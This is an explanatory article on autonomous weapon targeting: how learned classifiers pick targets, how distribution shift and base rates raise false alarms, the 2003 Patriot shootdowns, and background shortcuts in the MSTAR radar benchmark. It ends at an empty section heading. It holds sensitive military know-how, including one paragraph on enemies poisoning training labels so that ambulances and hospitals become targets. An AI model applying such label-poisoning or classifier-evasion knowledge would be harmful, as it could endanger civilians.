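# How training data shapes the targeting behaviour of autonomous weapons

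## How a weapon learns what counts as a target

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets by itself. Some analysts count landmines as an early, simple example. Newer designs combine cameras, radar or heat sensors with software that sorts the readings into categories such as "tank" or "civilian lorry". When engineers build that software with machine learning, a program derives the sorting rule from examples that people have collected and labelled, rather than engineers writing the rule by hand. The weapon then attacks whatever the rule places in a target category, so its targets depend partly on which examples people chose.

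International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and military targets and to attack only military targets. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires the attacker to treat that person as one. These duties fall on people, who are still bound by them when a program mistakes a lorry for a tank.

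The same recognition software can also serve in a decision-support system, which proposes or ranks targets for a human who decides whether to attack. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain that autonomous weapons are used when a mission is carried out, while decision-support systems also help earlier, when targets are found and listed. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to a lethal strike, whereas one by a decision-support system causes harm only if someone acts on it. How much protection this gives depends on that person, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the habit of relying too heavily on a machine's output, can turn the human into a passive approver.

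### From a sensor reading to an attack

A hypothetical loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until its software finds something to strike, carries a thermal camera. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes such machines in four stages: sense, understand, decide and act.

Some weapons use an infrared camera, which turns radiation from the ground into a grid of numbers. Others start from radar echoes, sound, radio emissions or vibrations in the earth, all of which *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kostopoulos, 2019) lists among the military's usual sources. These are all physical traces, and they indicate whose side an object is on only to the extent that this happens to correlate with its heat, shape or noise.

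Next, a detector searches the grid for objects and classifies each one. For every object it produces a score for each category on its list, say 0.86 for "tank", 0.11 for "lorry" and 0.03 for "background". Many classifiers obtain the score for category k from the formula

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_k is a raw number that the program computes from the image and the sum runs over all the categories. The division makes the scores add up to one, and this has an awkward consequence. An object that belongs to no category on the list, an unfamiliar farm machine for instance, still gets a full set of scores, and one of them has to be the highest. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, illustrate the problem with a classifier that knows only dogs and cats and receives a picture of a fox.

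The highest number a classifier gives to any category is its confidence score. A classifier can give 0.9 to each image in a group and be right about only seven in ten of them, so the score may not be the true probability that it is right, even though it looks like one.

The software then compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the object in the example counts as a tank and the munition attacks, provided that it is inside the permitted area and time window. If the threshold is 0.9, the munition keeps circling. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms (non-targets classified as targets) but makes the system miss more tanks. A decision-support system stops at this point and shows the object, and perhaps the score, to a person who decides what to do next.

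Training data determines most of what a weapon treats as a target before it is launched. The labels define the categories it can recognise. It learns to associate a certain heat pattern with "tank" from images carrying that label, but it may rely on a shortcut, such as a type of background that happened to appear with tanks in those images. The threshold for identifying a target also depends on data, because people usually choose it by testing several values on recorded examples.

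Kostopoulos points out that autonomous functions do not need machine learning, and Blanchard and Bruun describe weapons that work from pre-programmed target profiles, which are sets of technical indicators that the sensors check for. An engineer might write a rule like "attack any transmitter in this frequency band with this pulse pattern". Such a rule can lead the weapon to attack a civilian transmitter that fits the description, but anyone who has the rule can work out beforehand which signals will trigger an attack and argue about whether they should. A learned classifier stores its rule in a very large number of numerical weights that no person chose one by one, and reading them does not reveal which lorries it will mistake for tanks. The practical way to find out is to run it on images and count the mistakes.

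### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually divide their labelled examples into three parts. The program adjusts its weights on the training set. Developers use the validation set to compare versions of the program and choose settings such as the threshold. They hold back the test set until the end, then use it to estimate how the finished classifier will perform. Keeping the sets separate guards against memorising, since a program can score perfectly on images it has already processed and fail on new ones. For safety-critical systems, Hodge and colleagues want the learning process to have access only to the training set, and testers independent of the developers to check the result before deployment.

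The reasoning behind the procedure, and its weak point, show up in two formulas that Tamang and colleagues set out. Let x be an input, y its correct label, f(x) the classifier's answer and L the penalty for a wrong answer. Training makes the average penalty over n recorded examples small:

R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ_i L(f(x_i), y_i)

What matters in the field is the expected penalty over everything the weapon will actually encounter:

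R_true(f) = E[L(f(x), y)]

If the examples come from the same distribution as the encounters, and there are enough of them, the first quantity approaches the second, so training on recordings is effectively training for use. *Robustness quantification* (2025) observes that people often make this assumption without stating it. Using a test set does not remove the assumption, because developers normally take the test set from the same recordings. If every recording dates from July, the test will reveal whether a classifier has merely memorised its training examples, but not how well it will work in January.

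Image classifiers can lose accuracy on new data even under mild conditions. Recht and colleagues (2019), as summarised in *Smart Data Portfolios* (2025), built a new test set for ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and kept it closely related to the original. Classifiers that had done well on the old test set were notably less accurate on the new one, even though no one was trying to hide from the cameras.

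### Three ways for the data to stop fitting

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use:

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

P(x, y) is how often each input x occurs with each correct label y. It can be written as P(y|x)P(x) or P(x|y)P(y), and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on educational software, classifies distribution shifts by which of these factors changes.

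Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but the relationship between inputs and labels, P(y|x), does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. *A new take on modeling simulation for improved autonomy*, published by DSIAC, an American defence information centre, gives a military example in which a drone moves from a dense city to a coast. A tank on a beach is still a tank, but its image may have little in common with the tank images in the training set. Blurred lenses and vibrating mounts also change the images, so covariate shift can occur even when the weapon stays in the same place.

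The frequency of targets can also change. In this case, called label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) stays the same, meaning each kind of object looks as it did before. Suppose half of the vehicles in a training set are tanks, so that the detector has plenty of examples to learn from, and the army then uses it on a supply road where one vehicle in a thousand is a tank. The detector still recognises each vehicle as well as it did in the laboratory, but a much larger share of its alarms will be false.

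Finally, the correct label for an input can change. This is concept drift, in which P(y|x) changes even if P(x) does not. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) mentions changes in military uniforms, which disrupt the classification of combatants. Captured equipment would have the same effect. If one side captures fifty of the other's tanks and uses them, the images look the same, but the correct label for some of them changes from enemy to friend. Training on more images with the old labels would reinforce the mistake. The educational paper calls concept drift perhaps the hardest of the three shifts to adapt to, because P(y|x) is what a supervised classifier tries to estimate.

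War will often change several of these things at once, and separating them then helps mainly with diagnosis. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that a difference between distributions does not by itself establish that a system will fail. That depends on which features changed and whether the safety-relevant behaviour relies on them. A detector may still work well when roofs are a new colour, for example. The same paper adds that conditions may have changed even when the inputs look familiar.

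### One detector, two error rates

A small calculation with invented figures shows what a shift can do to a reported accuracy. A detector errs on 2% of images in open terrain and on 30% of images that show snow. If s is the share of images with snow, its average error is

0.02 × (1 − s) + 0.30 × s

In a test set with 5% snow, this gives an error rate of 0.019 + 0.015, or 3.4%. At a front where 60% of images show snow, the same detector's error rate is 0.008 + 0.180, or 18.8%. The rate rises more than fivefold because the mix of images is different, even though the software is the same.

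Making this calculation before the deployment requires the two separate error rates, but a summary is likely to give only the 3.4% average. The separate rates may also be imprecise. If 5% of 1,000 test images show snow, the snow error rate is based on 50 images and 15 errors, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 44%. The forecast for the snowy front then lies anywhere between about 12% and 27%. If the test set contains no snow, the forecast can't be calculated because the snow error rate is unknown.

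The average also combines missed tanks with false alarms. These are very different errors under the duty of distinction, and an attacker would want to know how often the detector's mistakes in snow involve marking civilian vehicles as targets.

### Representative of what?

Before training and testing on representative data can be a remedy, somebody has to state the place, time and enemy that the data should represent. Data is representative when its mix of conditions and objects matches that of the operational environment, so the test set with 5% snow may be an excellent match for a sector in October and a poor one in January.

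Safety engineers call such a statement the operational design domain, and Hodge and colleagues use it to separate problems that need different remedies. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, so no assurance about the detector applies to it. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training set has so few pictures of it that the model may not learn it. In other cases the training set has enough pictures, but the model still fails to learn the sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. Collecting more data is a straightforward remedy only for the rare sign.

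Collecting more training data for a weapon is hard. ComplexDiscovery's *The War on Data?*, which draws on a report from NATO's cyber defence centre, says that real military data tend to be highly classified and may be too scarce to train on. Many developers would therefore have to turn to simulation, which may not match the real world. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) finds that testing, too, can require more data than is feasible to collect. Peacetime exercises supply images of a military's own tanks on its own ranges, but fewer images of enemy tanks that are burnt-out or under netting, with refugees on the same road.

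The data that developers can collect also goes out of date. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* notes that the longer a conflict lasts, the further the environment may drift from the one in the training set. Biltgen, an analyst quoted by Breaking Defense (2020), expected a war to bring "weird things we've never seen before" and asked whether developers should bias training data towards the weird. The idea has some merit, but the frequencies in the training set would then deliberately differ from those on the battlefield, so developers would need a separate test set with realistic frequencies to measure how much the bias had reduced performance.

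An enemy has an interest in making the data wrong, and Kostopoulos describes several ways to do it. The enemy can stage misleading scenes for the sensors that collect data, jam the sensors so that no data arrives, or break into the stored training data and change the labels so that ambulances and hospitals become valid targets. Self-driving cars also face difficult conditions, such as fog and odd road signs, but other road users are generally not trying to defeat them. The operational design domain should therefore describe the enemy's behaviour, although this is the part its writers control least.

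### Failures that are certain but unspecified

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), generalises these difficulties. Holland Michel writes that an autonomous system in operation needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data used to develop and test it. War makes all four hard to achieve because conditions are harsh and changeable, and adversaries interfere. In a passage quoted in Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, he writes that there "will always be more variability" in battlefield data than in the sample on which developers build and verify a system. Performance in testing therefore does not carry over reliably to use, and some failures, the "known unknowns" of the title, are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

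*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists the usual causes of error: incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and differences between the data used in development and the data encountered in deployment. Popular Science describes an example from October 2020, in which an executive of a military sensor company presented a targeting algorithm on video and boasted that it could tell military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

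Soldiers who know that a camera confuses trees with people can watch for that error. Popular Science contrasts this with a hypothetical case in which an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for a group of people. If this never came up in testing, the soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until the shooting is over. More testing reduces the number of such surprises but cannot eliminate them. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in the United States argue that inputs, memory contents, missions and possible actions combine in so many ways that testers cannot cover even a representative sample.

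Holland Michel grants that every complex weapon fails, but in the statement that UNIDIR (2021) released with the report, he sets autonomous systems apart because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" is arguably too strong for the whole class. Snow, fog and dirty lenses are foreseeable problems, even if nobody can predict which image will cause a false alarm. We also cannot tell from this argument how often failures will occur, which a commander would need to know to compare an autonomous weapon with a tired gun crew.

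Hodge and colleagues recommend a technical safeguard called out-of-distribution detection, in which software monitors a system in operation and raises an alarm when the inputs no longer resemble those used in development. A weapon could then hold its fire. This would help most against changed inputs, though Tamang and colleagues caution that there is no established best practice for detecting shifts in complex real-world data. A monitor that checks only the inputs can't detect a change in meaning alone, because the captured tank looks the same as before.

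The uncertainty also affects the question of who is responsible for the harm. Spazian and colleagues consider a military organisation whose review of a weapon, constrained by the limits of testing, gave it no specific reason to expect a data problem. The organisation would not have to guard against that problem, and no one could reasonably blame it if civilians died as a result. Yet it knew that all autonomous systems fail, and this general knowledge might be a basis for anticipating harm. Spazian and colleagues call this a paradox and do not resolve it.

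## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, batteries of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. Patriot did not use machine learning at the time. Its computer compared the objects tracked by radar with criteria that engineers had programmed. The case is relevant to learned systems because official inquiries examined how Patriot picked its targets and found that its method was poorly suited to the conditions of the war.

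A Patriot battery can run in semi-automatic mode, where it fires only after an operator authorises the shot, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) counts Patriot among the weapons that for decades have been able to select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions.

Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a contractor's engineer told him where the automatic mode's engagement logic came from. It was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more crowded airspace, where it is more likely to misidentify a target. Early studies by Hawley and others suggested that the logic was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that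 it was unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army at first told units not to use automatic mode, but this changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed it to engage Iraqi Scud missiles in time.

### A Tornado that met the criteria

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry's findings. The pilot had just begun his descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot battery watching for ballistic missiles picked up the aircraft. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, coming directly towards them. The battery sent an electronic challenge, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, and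 received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, killing both men in the Tornado.

Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to its identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide. A Tornado descending towards its base met these criteria. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the findings to Parliament, also named the "wide classification criteria" as one of several causes.

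The crew's training had also focused too much on generic threats and too little on threats specific to Iraq and on spotting false alarms. The crew therefore had little practice in catching the false alarms that the broad criteria made more likely. Their doctrine also taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board believed that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

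Under tighter criteria, a battery set to recognise only the missiles Iraq was known to have might have missed one that Iraq had acquired in secret. The board's published summary does not estimate how many real missiles a narrower rule might miss. Its recommendation is still persuasive for a theatre in which friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles, but somebody would have had to weigh that risk before the war and reassess it as intelligence changed.

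### Other causes of the Tornado's loss

The board listed several contributory factors and did not rank them. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers electronic challenges, had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The ground crew had checked Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, before the engines started, and it appeared to work. However, the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement.

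The battery could also challenge aircraft with Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, but it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board suspected that this was why they had trouble getting the codes. It is unclear whether Mode 1 would have worked on an aircraft whose IFF had lost power. The missing equipment also meant that the crew saw less of the surrounding air traffic, and a fuller picture would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Planners had also written the return route without considering the positions of the Patriot batteries.

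The American account was much narrower. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew. This is compatible with the British findings, since a transponder reply would have stopped the attack, but it does not explain why the computer mistook a silent, descending bomber for a missile.

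### A missile track with no missile

After the Tornado incident, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing immediately. But on 2 April, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile, according to the Central Command investigation described in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The command centre ordered the threatened battery to launch status, and two interceptors destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

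According to Hawley, the officer in charge at battalion level told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The order led to an attack because the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so a ready launcher would fire by itself at anything the computer had already classified as one. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

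Accounts differ on what the computer got wrong. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, says that the system classified the aircraft as an attacking ballistic missile. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley says that electromagnetic interference with the radar produced a false missile track. In his account, the interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, the fault would lie in the radar data before classification, not in a generic threat library like the one the British board faulted in the Tornado shootdown. Narrower missile criteria would have helped only if the false track failed to meet them.

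An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the interceptors in flight. Hawley considers this criticism unfair hindsight. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that Central Command decided no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's procedure and training did not fit the campaign as a whole. The procedure was largely automatic and crews were trained to trust it, which suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,404 sorties, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003). That count leaves out special operations flights and Army helicopters.

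Bayes' rule shows how this ratio affects the meaning of an alarm. Let m be the number of missiles, a the number of friendly sorties, d the share of missiles that set off an alarm and f the share of friendly sorties that do. The probability that an alarm is correct is

P(missile | alarm) = d × m / (d × m + f × a)

The table uses invented rates for a detector that looks very good, with d at 99% and f at 0.1%. It holds these rates and the 41,000 friendly sorties constant and changes only the number of missiles.

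| Missiles | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41,000 | 40,590 | 41 | 99.9% |
| 1,200 | 1,188 | 41 | 97% |
| 23 | 22.8 | 41 | 36% |
| 9 | 8.9 | 41 | 18% |

An operator who trusts every alarm is almost always right in the first row and usually wrong in the last. The detector is the same in both rows, but the frequency of targets changes, which is the label shift described in the previous section.

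The number of missiles depends on which ones are counted. The Defense Science Board reported nine that threatened areas assigned to Patriot, while the Air Force recorded 19 launches of surface-to-surface missiles. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, quoted in *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), found 23 launches in an Army report and argued that Patriot should have intercepted nine more missiles than it did. Most alarms in the example would be false even with 23 missiles.

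TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1400 Iranian Missiles and Drones in Epic Fury* reports that US Army air defences stopped more than 1,200 ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones in a single operation, a number comparable to the 1,200 in the table. The table's 97% does not describe that operation, because several weapon systems shared the work and the number of friendly sorties in the table comes from 2003. It does suggest that a habit of trusting alarms could be reasonable in one war and dangerous in another.

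*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, two of them against friendly aircraft, so 18% of actual engagements were wrong. This figure is separate from the invented 18%, and it covers only the alarms that remained after other checks had removed some. A sortie is also a crude unit, because many flights never came near a battery and others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that about 60 Patriot units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could bring one down.

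IFF is the most important of these checks, and the formula shows how much its reliability matters. Suppose that the 0.1% refers to flight profile alone and that the system raises an alarm only if the object also fails to reply. Missiles never reply, so the correct alarms stay at 8.9. If 5% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, regardless of their flight profile, the false alarms drop from 41 to about 2, and 81% of alarms are correct. If 20% fail to reply, 52% of alarms are correct. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

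### What the Army changed

The first change came after the F/A-18 was lost, when the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for each engagement. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, and the restriction was still in force when he wrote in 2017.

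The British board's recommendations dealt mainly with the aircraft and the airspace. They included research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between planners and operators. The commander who reviewed the report added an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted a working Mode 4, better links between air defence systems, safe return corridors and more control for operators.

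The Army later updated Patriot's software, added oversight to firing decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. Instructors now encourage trainees to question the computer's classifications. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, by Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, describes a computer-based tool for practising firing decisions. But by 2017 courses had not become substantially longer, and crews still moved on before they were fully proficient. Hawley reports that similar incidents continued to occur in software tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

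The Army had also received warnings before the war. Hawley's 2007 report says that a series of operational tests had revealed misclassified tracks, but that developers did not fully fix the problem in software upgrades and crews' training did not cover it. More testing would not have been enough without a way to get the results to the crews.

### From written rules to learned ones

The base-rate calculation applies to a classifier learned from examples just as it does to a rule written by an engineer, because it uses only error rates and numbers of objects. The problem could be even harder to notice with a learned classifier, since a confidence score of 0.99 can look like a 99% chance that an alarm is correct.

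The generic threat library also closely resembles a training set assembled from missiles all over the world, which could teach a classifier to accept a wide range of flight profiles as hostile. Unlike Patriot's criteria, however, the training set could also include thousands of friendly aircraft descending to land, from which the classifier might learn to tell a Tornado from a missile better than a hand-written rule does. But if nearly all the friendly aircraft answered the IFF challenge, a missing reply would predict "missile" almost perfectly, and the classifier might rely on it as a shortcut. It would then mistake a friendly jet with a dead transponder for a missile, as Patriot did, unless developers had deliberately collected or simulated such cases.

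A learned classifier would be harder to investigate and repair. The British board could compare the Tornado's descent with written criteria, see that it met them and say which ones to tighten. With a learned classifier, investigators could replay the recorded track and vary it to see what changed the classification, but they would have no written criterion to correct. The developers would have to retrain the classifier, then check that it still recognised real missiles.

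Analysts disagree about how much the operators were to blame. Americans for Responsible Innovation treats brittleness as a design problem that operators cannot fix once a weapon is in service. Hawley also traces the shootdowns to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders made years earlier, but he thinks the technology may be the easiest part to improve. He also thinks people are very poor at supervising a machine that is nearly always right. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, lists the F/A-18 shootdown among its examples of fallible human judgement and argues that control should cover the whole targeting process, starting well before the decision to fire. The loss of the Tornado supports that view because the Patriot crew had about a minute to catch an error that came from criteria others had programmed long before, and operators of a learned classifier might have no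 more time.

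## The MSTAR radar benchmark and what its classifiers learned

Because a learned classifier has no written criteria like Patriot's, researchers change its inputs and see how its outputs change to find out what it relies on. In radar target recognition, they have done this mostly with an American collection of radar images from the 1990s called Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR). *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies in the field still use it. Classifiers trained on MSTAR score about 99% on its usual test, and they keep much of that accuracy when researchers remove the vehicle from the image.

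### Ten vehicles on grass

The images come from synthetic-aperture radar (SAR). An aircraft sends out radio pulses as it flies and records the echoes, and a computer combines the echoes from many points along the flight path as if one very long antenna had received them. A longer antenna gives finer detail, so a small radar can resolve features about 0.3 metres apart, at night and through cloud. Each pixel's brightness shows how strongly that patch of ground reflected the pulse. Metal corners appear as bright points, the vehicle leaves a dark shadow where it blocks the pulse, and grass and soil produce a grey speckle that radar engineers call clutter. *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, by Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, points out that an untrained person cannot tell the vehicles apart in such images.

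A vehicle's appearance in a radar image depends strongly on the depression angle (how steeply the radar points down) and the azimuth angle (which side of the vehicle faces the radar). MSTAR shows all sides of ten types of vehicle, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer. In the standard split, developers train a classifier on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test it on images taken at 15°. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reports 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images.

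The two sets differ in little else. The vehicles stand on grass in the centre of the image, and most of the public images come from the same location. A score of 99% therefore shows that a classifier can recognise these vehicles again in almost the same view and the same place.

### Other angles, variants and turrets

Researchers have devised more than fifty experimental set-ups with MSTAR, some of them harder than the standard split. *Classification and rejection of MSTAR data* (Ramamoorthy and Casasent, 2004) tested a classifier on variants of the ten vehicles and on "confusers", vehicles of other types that the classifier was supposed to reject. Confusers matter for a weapon because most vehicles on a road are not targets.

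Liu and colleagues report that many methods have since reached peak performance on MSTAR's popular angle and variant tests too. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the public collection lacks some vehicle types at the steeper angles and its scenes vary little.

Belloni and colleagues also used a dataset whose training and test images differ in more ways. Their group at Cranfield University made the radar images in a laboratory, using scale models of a T-64, a T-72 and a BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicle. The turret direction, depression angle and laboratory background all differ between the training and test images. A network trained on the original images alone scored 95.5% on MSTAR's standard split but 78.5% on the scale models, even though it had only three categories to choose from there.

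The researchers then varied the training images by shifting them and, for the scale models, adding artificial noise. The same network design scored 98.2% on MSTAR and 92.5% on the models, so the difference shrank from 17 points to under 6. The experiment shows how much training images matter when the network design stays the same, but it does not isolate the effect of the turrets, because several conditions changed together and the models' turrets are plastic.

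### Classifying a picture with no vehicle in it

MSTAR's clutter predicts the label in this collection but has no stable link to the vehicle, so a classifier can use it as a shortcut. According to Shaya, Schumacher and colleagues reported in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well because the training and test images shared the same clutter. In *SAR ATR of Ground Vehicles Based on LM-BN-CNN*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2018) noted that recent neural-network studies had ignored this problem, although most had cropped the images to the centre. When Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, it was right more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

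Shaya repeated the experiment with ConvNeXt, a modern image classifier. Shaya blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image, leaving a frame 16 pixels wide. After training on these frames, the network identified the missing vehicle in 73.3% of test images. It scored 99.1% on complete images.

Much of the information the classifiers use is further out than the ground right beside the vehicle, though that ground may contribute something. Radar energy can bounce between a vehicle and the ground next to it, so, as Belloni and colleagues point out, the nearby clutter may contain real information about the vehicle's shape. If this were the main source, accuracy should fall as the hole gets wider. Widening the hole from 64 to 96 pixels lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy only from 74.9% to 73.3%, while a smaller network's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 61.8%.

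These experiments show that MSTAR's background is enough to identify most of the vehicles, but not that a network trained on complete images uses it, because the networks in these experiments had nothing else to learn from. The vehicle alone is also enough. Shaya cites a 2018 experiment in which Heiligers and Huizing kept only the vehicle's pixels and got 97.2% accuracy. A network trained on complete images could therefore use the background, the vehicle or both.

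### What a network trained on complete images uses

Belloni and colleagues trained a network on complete MSTAR images, then blacked out parts of the test images. The network's accuracies are averages over the ten target types.

| Parts left visible | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Vehicle, shadow and clutter | 98% |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
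| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the clutter reduced the network's average accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle, but results varied widely between vehicle types. The network recognised the BTR-70, an armoured personnel carrier, in 6% of images when it had only the vehicle and in 70% when it had only the clutter. It recognised the ZSU-23-4, an anti-aircraft vehicle, in 99% of images from the vehicle alone. It recognised the ZIL lorry in 97% of images from the clutter alone, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network may default to the label "ZIL" when its confidence is low.

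This experiment tests the network's dependence on the background, but the network was not trained on images with black patches, so the patches themselves may account for some of the drop in accuracy. Geng and colleagues avoided the patches by replacing the clutter in the test images with other clutter. Shaya reports that accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%, even though the vehicles were still in the images.

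Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured the dependence with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. Here the players are the vehicle (V), the shadow (S) and the clutter (C). If v is the score that the network reaches with the listed parts visible, the clutter's contribution is

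φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(V,C) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(S,C) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(V,S,C) − v(V,S)]

Each bracket is the gain from revealing the clutter when certain other parts are already visible. For example, if we use the accuracies in the table and assume 10% for a blank image, the clutter contributes 33 points, the vehicle 41.5 and the shadow 13.5. These add up to the 88 points between guessing and the accuracy on the full image, so the clutter's share is about 38%.

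Li and colleagues compared eight networks, measuring the clutter's share with each network's raw score for the correct category instead of its accuracy. The share ranged from 27% to 50%. The network that relied most on clutter, a small version of ConvNeXt, also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%.

Part of the explanation is the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the vehicle's average brightness with that of its surroundings. The ratio varied between vehicle types but followed nearly the same pattern in the training and test images. All the fields were flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the plants affect the echo. When Li and colleagues adjusted the clutter's brightness to give each image a random ratio within the same narrow range, the clutter's share of the score fell. Large networks still relied on the clutter, apparently because they had memorised its texture.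 The collection records that might explain why the background differed between vehicle types are not public.

### The network that learned the weather

People often explain shortcuts with a much older story about tanks. In the version printed in 1992, which *Detecting Tanks* quotes, the army photographs a wood with and without tanks and trains an early neural network to tell the two sets apart. The network succeeds, but it has learned a difference in the weather between the two sets. In Fraser (1998), the story takes place in the 1980s and the Pentagon has 100 photographs of each kind. In other versions, the network learns the time of day or a difference in how the film was developed.

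The writer Gwern collected these versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concluded that the incident probably never happened. The essay's abstract, which Mateos (2017) quoted on a mailing list, mentions versions going back to 1992 and two related anecdotes from the 1960s. Gwern takes the contradictions between these accounts as signs of an urban legend that probably began as speculation.

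The computer scientist Ed Fredkin believed he was the source. He recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. If he remembered correctly, the network was real and his objection was reasonable, but his account does not include any test of the objection.

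MSTAR is a better example because researchers can obtain the images and repeat the experiments. It is also more worrying in one respect, because a classifier can rely on the background and still pass the test. MSTAR's test images have the same kind of background as its training images, whereas new photographs could reveal that a network had learned to recognise the weather.

### New scenes, sensors and angles

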